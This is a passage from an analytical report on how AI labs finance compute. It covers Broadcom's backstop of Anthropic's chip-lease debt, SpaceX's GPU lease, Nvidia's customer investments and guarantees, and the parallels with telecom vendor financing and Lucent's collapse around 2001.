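Epoch AI takes the deal as evidence that a shortage of financing is unlikely to stop frontier labs from buying more compute in the near term. The B tranche is important to its case because those investors have only the racks to protect them if Anthropic stops paying. But the B notes are just 13% of the debt. Also, the deal closed in June, and by May Anthropic's annualized revenue had already passed $47 billion, about five times its level at the end of 2025. Much of the financing for Anthropic's wider buildout was arranged in early 2026, when its revenue was much lower. The deal is strong evidence that a fast-growing lab can borrow on this scale with a supplier's support,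 but much weaker evidence of what a lab could borrow alone.

### How much is Broadcom's promise worth?

The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's backstop, because A2 investors are also repaid before B investors and would have accepted a lower rate even without the backstop.

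If investors would have wanted 7.5% for senior notes without a backstop, priority in repayment would explain one percentage point of the gap, and the backstop would explain the other 1.75 points, or $420 million a year. Nobody can observe the true split, because the SPV sold no senior notes without Broadcom's support.

The upper bound assumes that investors would have charged the same rate on a larger deal. The B notes show only what they charged to take Anthropic's risk on $4.5 billion. If the SPV had tried to sell all $34.5 billion without a backstop, it might have had to pay well over 8.5% to attract enough buyers, or it might not have found them. In either case, Broadcom's support was worth more to Anthropic than the difference in rates suggests.

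### What happens if Anthropic stops paying?

Broadcom has two main options after a default. It can take over the lease and pay the rent, presumably while looking for someone else to use the racks, or it can arrange a sale. The money from a sale goes first to the senior lenders (A1 and A2), and Broadcom covers anything they are still owed. The B lenders get only what is left after the senior lenders have been repaid in full.

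Suppose Anthropic defaults when the SPV still owes $20 billion of senior debt and $4 billion of junior debt, and the racks sell for $12 billion. The senior lenders get all $12 billion, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $8 billion they are owed. The junior lenders get nothing. The next table shows how the result changes with the sale price.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders recover | Junior lenders recover |
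|---|---|---|---|
| $24bn | $0 | $20bn | $4bn |
| $22bn | $0 | $20bn | $2bn |
| $12bn | $8bn | $20bn | $0 |
| $5bn | $15bn | $20bn | $0 |

*A hypothetical default, ignoring selling costs and unpaid interest.*

The junior lenders lose money if the racks sell for less than $24 billion, but Broadcom pays only if they sell for less than $20 billion. The senior lenders lose money only if the racks sell for too little and Broadcom also fails to pay.

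Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion, although the senior notes total $30 billion. The staged payments probably explain the difference. Broadcom's exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent, so Anthropic may have repaid some of the early borrowing before the SPV draws the last of it. Quartz says Broadcom must cover the full outstanding balance of the senior notes, which would fit this explanation.

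The racks could be hard to sell. Far fewer companies are set up to use TPUs than Nvidia's chips, and if Anthropic were in trouble because demand for AI had fallen generally, other buyers might have spare chips too. Broadcom's promise is therefore more important to the senior lenders than the collateral.

Broadcom could probably afford to pay for one failed customer in an otherwise healthy market. It generated $10.5 billion of cash from operations in the quarter ended May 3, 2026, so an $8 billion payment would take less than one quarter's cash flow. The full $29 billion would take nearly three. But a general slump would reduce that cash flow. Semiconductors brought in 68% of Broadcom's revenue that quarter, and custom AI chips and AI networking products drove most of the growth in semiconductor revenue. Broadcom's five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of its total revenue. This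 is wrong-way risk, where a guarantor is weakest in the same conditions that cause lenders to call on its guarantee. Hepp compares Broadcom's position with that of the bond insurers before the 2008 financial crisis.

This risk would grow if Broadcom gave similar guarantees to other labs. The first deal shares the AI XPV name with a wider program, which Apollo (2026) says is designed to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. The first $35 billion pays for slightly more than one gigawatt. If Broadcom backed the whole program on the same terms, it could owe hundreds of billions of dollars.

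### Does the debt stay off Anthropic's balance sheet?

The SPV's notes are not Anthropic's debt, as The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) emphasized shortly before the deal closed. But under the lease rules, Anthropic has much less room to keep its obligations off its balance sheet than Meta has at Hyperion.

Meta's four-year commitment covers only a fraction of the cost of its campus, but Anthropic's five years of rent must repay most or all of the cost of the racks. If the rent repays $34.5 billion over five years with 6% interest, and Anthropic discounts those payments at 8.5%, their present value is about $32 billion. Anthropic would add this lease liability to its balance sheet gradually as the racks arrive, and the total would be almost as large as the SPV's debt.

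Anthropic's listing filing supports part of this calculation. According to Global Data Center Hub, the filing gives a five-year term for Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom. It also lists about $321.4 billion of leases of all kinds that Anthropic had signed but that had not started as of June 30, 2026. Most of the racks in the June deal had not arrived by then, so their leases were probably in that total instead of on the balance sheet.

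Anthropic also has to classify the lease as an operating lease or a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase on credit. The classification mainly affects how it reports the cost over time. ASC 842 requires finance treatment if, among other tests, the lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining life or the present value of the rent is substantially all of the asset's value. Many companies use thresholds of 75% and 90% for these two tests. A five-year lease would cover 83% of a six-year life, and rent with a present value of $32 billion would be about 93% of the racks' $34.5 billion value. On these assumptions, Anthropic would have to classify the lease as a finance lease. Operating treatment would be easier to justify if the racks had a much longer life and the rent left a large part of their cost unpaid.

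Anthropic can also borrow from Broadcom to pay rent on chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a March 2026 agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for quarterly lease payments. Interest is normally 9%, or 13% during a breach, and is added to the debt each quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of rent would become about $1.09 billion of debt after a year.

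These notes would be Anthropic's own debt, unlike the notes the SPV sold in June. They apply to chips that an Anthropic subsidiary leases directly from Broadcom. The June investors took over some of Broadcom's customer leases, so the two arrangements may have started with the same equipment, but it isn't clear how much they still overlap. If Anthropic used the notes heavily, it could run chips for some time before paying for them in cash, and its debt would grow even while it met its rent on schedule.

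### How does SpaceX's chip lease differ?

On December 1, 2026, SpaceX signed a lease for up to $51.3 billion of AI chips and related equipment. At full size, the lease would be larger than Anthropic's deal. An entity managed by an Apollo affiliate will buy the equipment in batches. Before each purchase, SpaceX pays 15% of the cost as initial rent, or about $7.7 billion in total if it leases the full amount. It then repays the other 85% over 19 quarters at a fixed interest rate averaging about 8.28%.

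EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) described the lease as exceeding an earlier $44 billion financing that also involved Apollo. Given the breakdown above, the two figures are probably for the same transaction, since 85% of $51.3 billion is about $43.6 billion.

SpaceX now pays 15% upfront, which the terms under negotiation in October did not require. Under those earlier terms, it expected to make about $40 billion of principal payments on leases lasting slightly over five years, according to The Express Tribune's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026). The upfront payment gives the lessor some protection if the chips lose value quickly, but less than the 30% in CoreWeave's August loan. On $10 billion of chips, SpaceX would still owe about $4.9 billion after two years, when chips with a three-year life would be worth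 only $3.3 billion.

The lessor therefore depends heavily on SpaceX's ability to pay. SpaceX has investment-grade ratings from all three major agencies, and no supplier is known to have guaranteed its rent. SpaceX's 8.28% lease rate is close to the 8.5% on Anthropic's unsupported B notes. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the B lenders are also repaid last and a lease rate may include the lessor's profit.

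Second Order by TKN estimates that, with every batch running, SpaceX would pay about $3.2 billion a quarter in rent at first. The SpaceX segment that includes its AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Electricity, buildings and staff would cost extra, and SpaceX owes the rent even if the chips are idle.

xAI, the lab that created the Grok models SpaceX now sells, was already using off-balance-sheet debt in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025). The new lease will probably not keep obligations off SpaceX's balance sheet for long. SpaceX can buy the equipment for a nominal price once it has made all the payments, and if it leaves early it must pay the outstanding balance plus compensation to the lessor. ASC 842 treats a lease as a finance lease when the tenant is reasonably certain to use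 an option to buy, and SpaceX would have little reason to decline this one. secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026), an automated summary of the October filing, also calls it a finance lease. SpaceX has not said how it will report the deal, but the liability should start to appear when the first chips arrive, which it expects in the first half of 2027.

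## How do chip makers and cloud providers finance their own customers?

Broadcom's promise to Anthropic's lenders is one form of vendor financing. Suppliers also buy shares in their customers, give customers shares in the supplier, and promise to rent capacity that a customer can't sell. Each gives the customer more money or better access to loans. Critics call this circular financing, because the customer spends some of the money on the supplier's products. The risks vary a lot. A supplier that buys shares, for example, spends cash at once, whereas a guarantor pays only if something goes wrong.

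### Buying shares in the customer

In September 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would build at least 10 gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia would invest the money as each gigawatt came into use. The companies signed only a nonbinding letter of intent. *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI would lease the chips instead of buying them. Nvidia would therefore have borne the depreciation and the risk of owning chips nobody wanted.

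Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI never became a binding contract. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into a larger OpenAI funding round. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said the following month that the company would probably not invest the full $100 billion.

Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 26, 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025, according to its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026). It had also committed to invest another $25 billion, subject to conditions, in AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies.

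### Who pays for the rest of the chips?

NewStreet Research estimated that every $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI would bring Nvidia $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. If OpenAI spent all of Nvidia's investment on these chips, it would still need $25 billion from its revenue, other investors or lenders. For the full $100 billion plan, it would have needed $250 billion from these sources.

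Under the plan, Nvidia would contribute about $10 billion per gigawatt, so the $35 billion is roughly the cost of one gigawatt of chips. It excludes buildings and power infrastructure, which would add about $13 billion based on Van Nieuwerburgh's typical costs. OpenAI would then need about $38 billion per gigawatt from sources other than Nvidia, nearly four times Nvidia's contribution.

The investment could pay off for Nvidia even if its OpenAI shares did badly. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, is about 75%, so $35 billion of sales would bring roughly $26 billion of gross profit.

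| Nvidia's $10bn of OpenAI shares become worth | Gross profit on the chips | Gain or loss on the shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $26bn | +$10bn | $36bn |
| $10bn | $26bn | $0 | $26bn |
| $5bn | $26bn | −$5bn | $21bn |
| $0 | $26bn | −$10bn | $16bn |

*A hypothetical calculation that assumes OpenAI pays for all the chips. It ignores taxes and operating expenses.*

The table makes two assumptions that favor the deal. It assumes that OpenAI would not have bought the same chips without the investment. If it would have, Nvidia would have earned the $26 billion anyway, and no extra earnings would offset a loss on the shares. The bottom row also assumes that OpenAI pays for every chip before its shares become worthless. A customer in that much trouble would probably cancel orders or stop paying rent, so Nvidia could lose both its investment and its future sales.

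Nvidia's exposure would also be larger if it helped OpenAI raise the other $25 billion. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared Nvidia's stakes in its customers to parents co-signing a mortgage. Kahn reports that startups building data centers have often paid interest of up to 15%, compared with 6% to 9% for a large, established company, and that Nvidia's backing helped OpenAI and CoreWeave borrow at rates closer to the lower range. But unlike a co-signer, a shareholder doesn't owe the company's debts, so lenders who rely on Nvidia's stake alone are betting that it would choose to rescue its customer.

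### Giving the customer shares

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, offered OpenAI its own shares instead of cash. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at a fixed price of one cent each.

OpenAI's warrants for 160 million AMD shares vest, or become usable, in stages. The first batch vests when OpenAI deploys its first gigawatt of AMD chips, and the rest vest as its purchases grow. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, the shares would be worth $96 billion.

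OpenAI could sell the AMD shares and use the proceeds to pay for more chips. AMD spends no cash, but the deal costs its existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company. The deal also leaves AMD less exposed to OpenAI than Nvidia is through its investment, because if OpenAI fails, AMD loses a customer but has no OpenAI shares to write off.

This support depends on AMD's share price, which rose by almost a quarter on the day of the announcement. In a slump, the warrants would be worth less, and its shares might miss the price targets just when OpenAI most needed the money.

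### Promising to buy unsold capacity

Nvidia supports CoreWeave partly by agreeing to be its customer of last resort. Under a $6.3 billion agreement from September 2025, Nvidia must buy CoreWeave's unsold cloud capacity through April 2032. Nvidia would pay nothing under the agreement if CoreWeave sold all its capacity to other customers.

CoreWeave can therefore buy chips with less fear that they will sit idle, and its lenders have another source of payment. If Nvidia had to pay, it would at least get computing capacity it could use for research. But the promise carries the same wrong-way risk as Broadcom's, because Nvidia would probably have to pay when its own chip sales were falling.

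Nvidia has since used a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. By July 2026, it had committed $36 billion to capacity at AI clouds that buy its products. These clouds can take capacity back from Nvidia and sell it to someone who pays more, and Nvidia's commitment falls as other customers use the capacity. In some cases, Nvidia also receives a share of what those customers pay. It has separately signed about $20 billion of data-center leases, with terms of around 15 years, and expects to transfer them to other companies before the leases begin. If no one takes them, Nvidia will be the tenant.

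### Guaranteeing the customer's rent

Google uses its credit to help Fluidstack, the neocloud that will house Anthropic's TPU racks. Fluidstack rents data centers from other companies, which borrow to build them. Google has promised to cover part of the rent at five sites if Fluidstack doesn't pay. Those sites have about $15.2 billion of debt in total.

TeraWulf, a Bitcoin miner that moved into AI data centers, is the landlord at Lake Mariner, a campus in New York State. In August 2025, Google agreed to back $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations there, which let TeraWulf borrow. In return, TeraWulf gave Google warrants for about 73 million shares, or roughly 14% of the company. Google also gained a place to run the chips it designs without having to build or own the site.

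The $15.2 billion is the landlords' debt, not Google's potential loss, because Google has guaranteed only specified amounts of rent. If Fluidstack defaulted, the landlord could also look for another tenant. However, a default would probably reduce the value of the TeraWulf shares that Google received for taking this risk.

### What has Nvidia guaranteed for OpenAI in Ohio?

In August 2026, Nvidia gave a much larger guarantee of the same kind, covering up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations. SB Energy, an arm of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, is developing a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has agreed to rent about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. In exchange for the guarantee, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions.

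According to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee and a separate deal to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips. On August 21, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* that Nvidia had cut the proposed initial guarantee to less than $120 billion.

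Nvidia may have postponed some of the risk instead of giving it up. It has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts as the site grows. At the same amount per gigawatt, that would add about $94 billion, bringing the total to almost $200 billion. Nvidia alone decides whether to use the option, so it can first see how OpenAI performs.

The $105 billion is the most Nvidia could owe, and it currently owes none of it. The campus will open in nine phases, and the guarantee for each phase generally takes effect when its lease begins. Nvidia expects to complete the first phase in its 2029 fiscal year, which runs from early 2028 to early 2029. Its maximum payment for each phase falls over the course of a 20-year lease. The guarantee also ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia carries the risk mainly while OpenAI's credit is weak. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now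 its interim chief executive, said in November that the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

If OpenAI defaults after a lease starts, Nvidia must pay defined portions of the rent and power bills. It doesn't have to cover the full cost of the site or everything OpenAI owes, so SB Energy and its lenders could still lose money on the rest. The guarantee also doesn't cover chips. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the typical cost of computing equipment at about $28 billion per gigawatt, so filling 4.25 gigawatts would cost around $119 billion more.

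Nvidia's other guarantees are growing too. Its total potential exposure rose from $108.5 billion in the August filing to $118 billion by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The cap on its Ohio guarantee was still $105 billion, so guarantees for other partners must have risen from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Nvidia had made no payments under any of the guarantees by that date.

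### The $500 billion financing platforms

On August 10, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced plans for financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The platforms would raise more than $500 billion over time to help AI labs, cloud companies and other businesses pay for Nvidia's systems. Gillespie (2026) reported that the new debt would be secured by compute. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said he had approached only these six firms and none had refused (Gillespie, 2026).

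Nvidia and the firms had signed memorandums of understanding but not final agreements. Nvidia still described the partnerships as "subject to definitive agreements" when it reported its results later that month. The $500 billion is therefore a target for money from outside investors. In a post answering questions about the plan, Nvidia said it was not a single fund, a commitment to one customer or Nvidia revenue.

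Most of the risk is supposed to stay with those investors, and Roytburg (2026) describes the platforms as a way for Nvidia to limit its own exposure. But Nvidia may support the residual value of some projects, up to 25% of each project. Nvidia called this level of support substantially lower than in other compute financings. Broadcom's backstop covers about 87% of the debt in Anthropic's chip deal.

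Nvidia hasn't explained who would take the first loss. Suppose it supports a $10 billion project up to the 25% limit, or $2.5 billion, and the used chips sell for $1 billion instead of the $4 billion investors expected. If Nvidia covers the first $2.5 billion of the $3 billion shortfall, investors lose $500 million. If investors absorb the first $2 billion, Nvidia pays $1 billion. If Nvidia covers a quarter of the shortfall, it pays $750 million. All three arrangements would fit the limit, but investors would have much less reason to worry about the value of the chips under the first.

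The next table separates the agreements Nvidia has signed from those that remain plans.

| Support from Nvidia | Status | Most Nvidia could pay | Who takes the first loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's unsold capacity | Signed September 2025 | $6.3bn | Nvidia, on capacity it must buy |
| Capacity at AI clouds | Signed | $36bn | Nvidia, on capacity others don't use |
| OpenAI's rent and power in Ohio | Signed August 2026; takes effect as leases begin | $105bn | Nvidia, on the payments it guaranteed |
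| Financing for $350bn of OpenAI's chips | Press reports of talks | Unknown | Unknown |
| $500bn platforms | Memorandums of understanding, August 2026 | Up to 25% of some projects | Not disclosed |

*The $36 billion may include the CoreWeave agreement.*

### When is a supplier-financed sale real revenue?

A sale can be genuine even if the supplier helped the customer pay for it. US accounting rules let a company report revenue when it delivers a product under a contract with real commercial substance, if it will probably collect the money. If OpenAI pays for $35 billion of chips and uses them to serve its customers, Nvidia has made a real sale. Nvidia's purchase of OpenAI shares is a separate transaction, as long as it pays a fair price.

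If Nvidia overpays for OpenAI's shares, the excess is in effect a discount on the chips it sells OpenAI. Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares worth $7 billion and sells OpenAI $35 billion of chips. Accounting rules require a seller to subtract payments to a customer from its revenue unless it gets something separate of equal value in return, so Nvidia should subtract the extra $3 billion and report $32 billion in revenue. The overpayment is hard to measure because a private company's shares have no public market price, and a large investor like Nvidia can help set the price.

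AMD's warrants are a clearer case of a discount because AMD receives no investment in exchange. As it sells the chips, AMD has to subtract the warrants' value, estimated as of the date it granted them, from its revenue. If the warrants on a $10 billion order were worth $1 billion on that date, AMD would report $9 billion of revenue. It would still report $9 billion if its share price later tripled, even though the shares it handed over would be worth far more.

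Deals in which a chip maker rents back its own products are harder to judge. Kahn describes an agreement under which Nvidia would pay the neocloud Lambda $1.3 billion over four years to use about 10,000 Nvidia chips, or about $3.70 per chip per hour. Lambda had bought the chips with loans secured by them. By Nvidia's figures, a one-year rental of an H100, a chip from an older generation, cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025, while the newer B200 has rented for more than $5. If Lambda supplied H100s, Nvidia would be paying about twice the market rate, and the excess would look like a subsidy for its own sales. The price could be ordinary if the chips were newer. Nvidia does have a use for rented compute, since it trains its own AI models and has a further $29 billion of cloud commitments for its research.

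These sales would be improper if the companies traded only to inflate their revenue. For instance, a supplier could pay a customer $10 billion for services it didn't need, and the customer could send the money back for chips it didn't need. Both would report $10 billion of sales, though neither would have gained anything. Kahn recalls that the fiber-optic company Global Crossing made such matched deals before its bankruptcy, often at the end of a quarter to meet sales forecasts. He considers this worse than vendor financing and does not accuse Nvidia of it. Secret side agreements would also be improper, such as a promise that the customer could return the chips or never pay for them.

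### Is AI demand circular?

Most critics accept that Nvidia delivers real chips to customers who want them. They worry that Nvidia's support makes demand look stronger than it would be otherwise. Goldberg called the deals "bubble-like behavior", and Kahn found it hard to trace the money because the companies are connected in several ways. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and CoreWeave, OpenAI rents compute from CoreWeave, and CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips.

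Some of the evidence for this criticism is weaker than it looks. Kahn estimated that CoreWeave had spent about $7.5 billion on Nvidia's chips and concluded that all the money Nvidia had invested in CoreWeave had come back as revenue. But he valued Nvidia's stake at about $3 billion, and that was its market value, not what Nvidia had paid. Most of the money for the chips must have come from elsewhere, and CoreWeave's lenders supplied much of it.

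Kahn also thought in September 2025 that supplier financing accounted for a fairly small share of Nvidia's revenue. That is less certain now, because Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year. This was equal to 24% of its revenue in that period, compared with about 1% the year before. The share of sales that these investments paid for is probably well below 24%, since some of the money went to companies that aren't customers and some of the rest will pay for salaries, buildings or later purchases.

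Nvidia's profits now also depend partly on its customers' valuations. Gains on shares made up $23.7 billion, or 17%, of its pre-tax income in those six months. These gains don't count as revenue, and they come from all its holdings, not just its stakes in customers. They would turn into losses if investors became pessimistic about AI companies.

Nvidia replies that the demand comes from labs, businesses and governments that are putting AI to use. It says the $500 billion platforms answer the charge of circular financing because outside investors will judge each project independently and supply most of the money. Anthropic's junior lenders lent without a guarantee from Broadcom, which gives this argument some support. Nvidia also has many customers that don't need its help. According to EconoTimes, Kress estimated that the major frontier labs would contribute about 15% of Nvidia's data-center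 revenue in 2026, though it is unclear whether this includes chips that cloud companies buy to serve the labs. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter.

Rental prices are better evidence of demand for chips than investors' willingness to lend. Nvidia reports that the one-year rate for an H100 rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. If Nvidia's financing had mainly put unwanted chips into data centers, rents should have fallen. But the increase isn't conclusive, because some companies renting chips pay with money they raised from Nvidia and other suppliers.

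The argument about independent investors also fits the platforms better than the Ohio campus. Nvidia's support for the platforms is limited, so their investors would probably still have to care whether the customer can pay and what the chips are worth. Axios reported that the Ohio guarantee was meant to let the developer borrow on better terms than OpenAI's credit would allow. Lenders there can rely partly on Nvidia, so their willingness to lend is weaker evidence that they believe in OpenAI.

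Investors seem to distinguish between these risks too. When the press first reported the larger Ohio plan, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% in a morning. The price of insurance against a default on Nvidia's bonds rose more within a day than it had since active trading began the previous November. Investors had learned that Nvidia's fortunes might depend more heavily on a money-losing customer, though Nvidia was in no danger of defaulting.

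Neoclouds pose a similar problem for Nvidia. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for these companies. The figure in the title probably includes the Ohio guarantees, since Nvidia's August filing showed total guarantees and related commitments of $164.5 billion, most of it for OpenAI. *Huang* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia was in talks in October to back Firmus, a neocloud whose share offering had failed. If Nvidia goes ahead, it will take a risk that stock-market investors had just turned down.

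## What went wrong when telecom suppliers financed their customers?

Telecom suppliers took similar risks in the late 1990s. Lucent, Nortel and Cisco made equipment for phone and internet networks, and they lent new carriers money to buy it. Many of these carriers had little revenue and needed new capital to keep up their payments. When investors stopped providing it in late 2000 and early 2001, carriers defaulted on their loans and stopped ordering equipment at about the same time. The lost orders probably hurt the suppliers more than the bad loans did. Even Cisco, which had lent relatively little, had to write off more than $2 billion of unsold equipment and parts.

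### How did the loans work?

The US opened local phone service to competition in 1996, and many new companies began building networks. They needed expensive equipment before they had many customers, and suppliers competed for their orders partly by offering credit. Ammar Hanafi, a Cisco executive, said in early 2001 that customers had judged suppliers on their financing as well as their products, according to eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall*. Some of Lucent's customers wouldn't consider a bid without financing.

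The suppliers did not plan to keep most of these loans. Lucent hoped to sell its loans to banks and other investors so that it could lend again. Its ability to sell a loan also affected its reported sales, because Lucent considered this when deciding whether to count the financed sale as revenue.

Suppose a supplier sells a carrier $1 billion of equipment that cost $600 million to make, and lends the carrier the full price. The supplier reports a $400 million profit but has received no cash. If a bank buys the loan for $1 billion, the supplier gets its money and the bank takes on the risk that the carrier won't repay. If no bank wants the loan and the carrier fails before repaying anything, the supplier might get $100 million for the used equipment. It would then have lost $500 million of the $600 million it spent making the equipment, and it would get no more orders from that carrier.

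The second outcome became common in 2001 because the carriers and the suppliers relied on the same capital markets. The investor Tunguz (2025) writes that new carriers could raise billions of dollars in January 2001 but nothing by April. He counts 47 bankruptcies among them between 2000 and 2003. Nortel also found it much harder in 2001 to pass its loans to outside lenders. Suppliers therefore had to keep the loans as the borrowers began to fail.

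### How much did the suppliers lend?

Tunguz repeats three widely cited totals for this lending to customers: $8.1 billion at Lucent, $3.1 billion at Nortel and $2.4 billion at Cisco. Documents from the time confirm the Lucent figure but not the other two, and show that customers had drawn only part of the money.

| Supplier | Often-cited total | Total promised | Drawn by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
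| Lucent, September 2000 | $8.1bn | $8.1bn | $2.0bn |
| Nortel, December 2000 | $3.1bn | $5.6bn | $1.5bn |
| Cisco, around the start of 2001 | $2.4bn | About $2bn | $475m of loans, plus leases |

*Lucent's figures include guarantees. Nortel's add back $433 million that it had already set aside for losses.*

The Lucent and Nortel figures come from each company's 2001 annual report (*Form 10-K*). The lower total for Nortel may come from a different date, since its chief executive said that undrawn credit fell from $4.1 billion to $2.8 billion in the first three months of 2001, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Cisco's total is the least certain, and most of it was leases.

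The amount customers had drawn was a poor guide to what Lucent could lose. In the year after September 2000, Lucent's total commitments fell to $5.3 billion, but the drawn part rose to $3.0 billion, and Lucent set aside $2.1 billion for losses on it. Lucent charged $2.2 billion to its 2001 accounts for bad debts, including ordinary unpaid bills. Three customers, including the US carrier WinStar and the Australian carrier One.Tel, accounted for about $1.3 billion of this. Lucent charged another $1.3 billion in 2002 and recovered a net $223 million in 2003. Its losses over the three years were about 40% of its September 2000 commitments.

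The total credit promised would have overstated the danger, though. Nortel's undrawn commitments fell to $1.6 billion by the end of 2001, partly because Nortel could reduce or withdraw credit when customers failed to meet the borrowing conditions or cut their orders.

Bad debts were also a fairly small part of Lucent's losses. It lost about $19.9 billion before tax on its continuing business in fiscal 2001, and the $2.2 billion charge for bad debts was 11% of that. Restructuring cost $11.4 billion, as Lucent cut jobs, closed product lines and wrote off businesses it had bought during the boom.

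Lucent's revenue fell 26% to $21.3 billion in fiscal 2001 (The Register, *$8.8bn loss but Lucent predicts return to profit in 2002*, 2001), which implies about $28.8 billion the year before. By fiscal 2002 it was $12.3 billion (Associated Press, *Lucent Reports Net Loss of $2.81 Billion in Fourth Quarter*, 2002), though part of that drop came from the sale of Lucent's optical fiber business rather than weaker demand. Tunguz measures the fall from a 1999 peak of $37.9 billion, which makes it look larger, but that total appears to include businesses that Lucent later sold or separated.

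Lucent was a weak lender even before the crash. It reported profits from continuing operations of $2.4 billion in fiscal 1999 and $1.4 billion in fiscal 2000, but those operations used $1.6 billion and $0.7 billion of cash. By September 2000, Lucent was waiting an average of 114 days for customers to pay. By August 2001, all three major agencies rated its debt below investment grade, and it could no longer borrow in the short-term corporate debt market.

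### What happened between Lucent and WinStar?

WinStar was building a broadband network, and Lucent was both its main supplier and one of its largest lenders. The appeals judge Sloviter (2009) described the relationship in detail in *Schubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc*, which upheld most of a ruling against Lucent.

In October 1998, Lucent gave WinStar a $2 billion credit line, secured by almost everything WinStar owned. WinStar agreed to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay a surcharge.

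This worked for a while. In May 2000, a group of banks lent WinStar $1.15 billion, and WinStar used this and other money to repay the roughly $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. Lucent could have stopped lending then without a loss. But it wanted to keep a good customer, so it immediately gave WinStar a second credit line of up to $1 billion at a time, this time with a claim on only some of WinStar's assets.

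The bankruptcy court found that Lucent then used the loans to make WinStar buy things it did not need. WinStar's purchases in the last month of a quarter, when Lucent was trying to meet its sales targets, averaged eight times those in other months. Some of the goods never left Lucent's warehouse. In September 2000, Lucent proposed a $25 million software sale, which grew to $135 million in less than nine days. The court found that less than $20 million of the software had value to WinStar. Lucent funded the purchase with credits that the two companies dated after the end of the quarter.

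These purchases pushed WinStar's debt to Lucent above $500 million, which gave Lucent the right to demand that WinStar refinance it. Other lenders would have taken such a demand as a sign that WinStar was in serious trouble. According to the court, Lucent deliberately waited until December, when Siemens lent WinStar $200 million and private investors put in $270 million. Lucent insisted on receiving the Siemens money, and WinStar sent it $188.2 million the same day. In March 2001, Lucent refused to provide about $62 million more for work that a WinStar subsidiary had already done. WinStar filed for bankruptcy on April 18.

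Lucent argued that it had only bargained hard and used its contractual rights. The judges accepted that a lender can press for repayment, but found that Lucent had also forced WinStar into purchases that made no sense for it. They therefore treated Lucent as an "insider", so WinStar's trustee could recover payments made up to a year before the bankruptcy instead of only 90 days. Lucent had to return the $188.2 million, and its remaining claims, worth roughly $900 million on paper, moved behind those of all the other creditors.

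WinStar's lawyers thought the case could set a precedent for vendor financing, according to CFO magazine. The case suggests that a supplier can lose its rights as a lender if it has too much power over a customer and abuses that power. But the facts were extreme. WinStar's own managers helped arrange some of the deals, and the bankruptcy court called the company's conduct "at times, no less questionable than Lucent's".

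### Which practices broke the rules?

Lucent's loans were lawful, and it disclosed them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2004) objected to how Lucent had counted sales, alleging that it had improperly reported about $1.15 billion of revenue in fiscal 2000. The SEC also alleged that in at least ten deals, staff had offered customers side agreements, credits or other incentives, and had hidden some of them from Lucent's own accountants. Lucent settled without admitting or denying the charges and paid a $25 million penalty for failing to cooperate with the investigation.

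Lucent's software deal with WinStar involved both vendor financing and improper accounting. Lucent could lawfully lend WinStar money to buy software, but it could not lawfully report the revenue in September while hiding credits that would help pay for the purchase. Lucent's accounting violations explain little of its decline. They involved $1.15 billion, about 4% of its revenue in 2000, and its annual revenue fell by more than $16 billion over the next two years.

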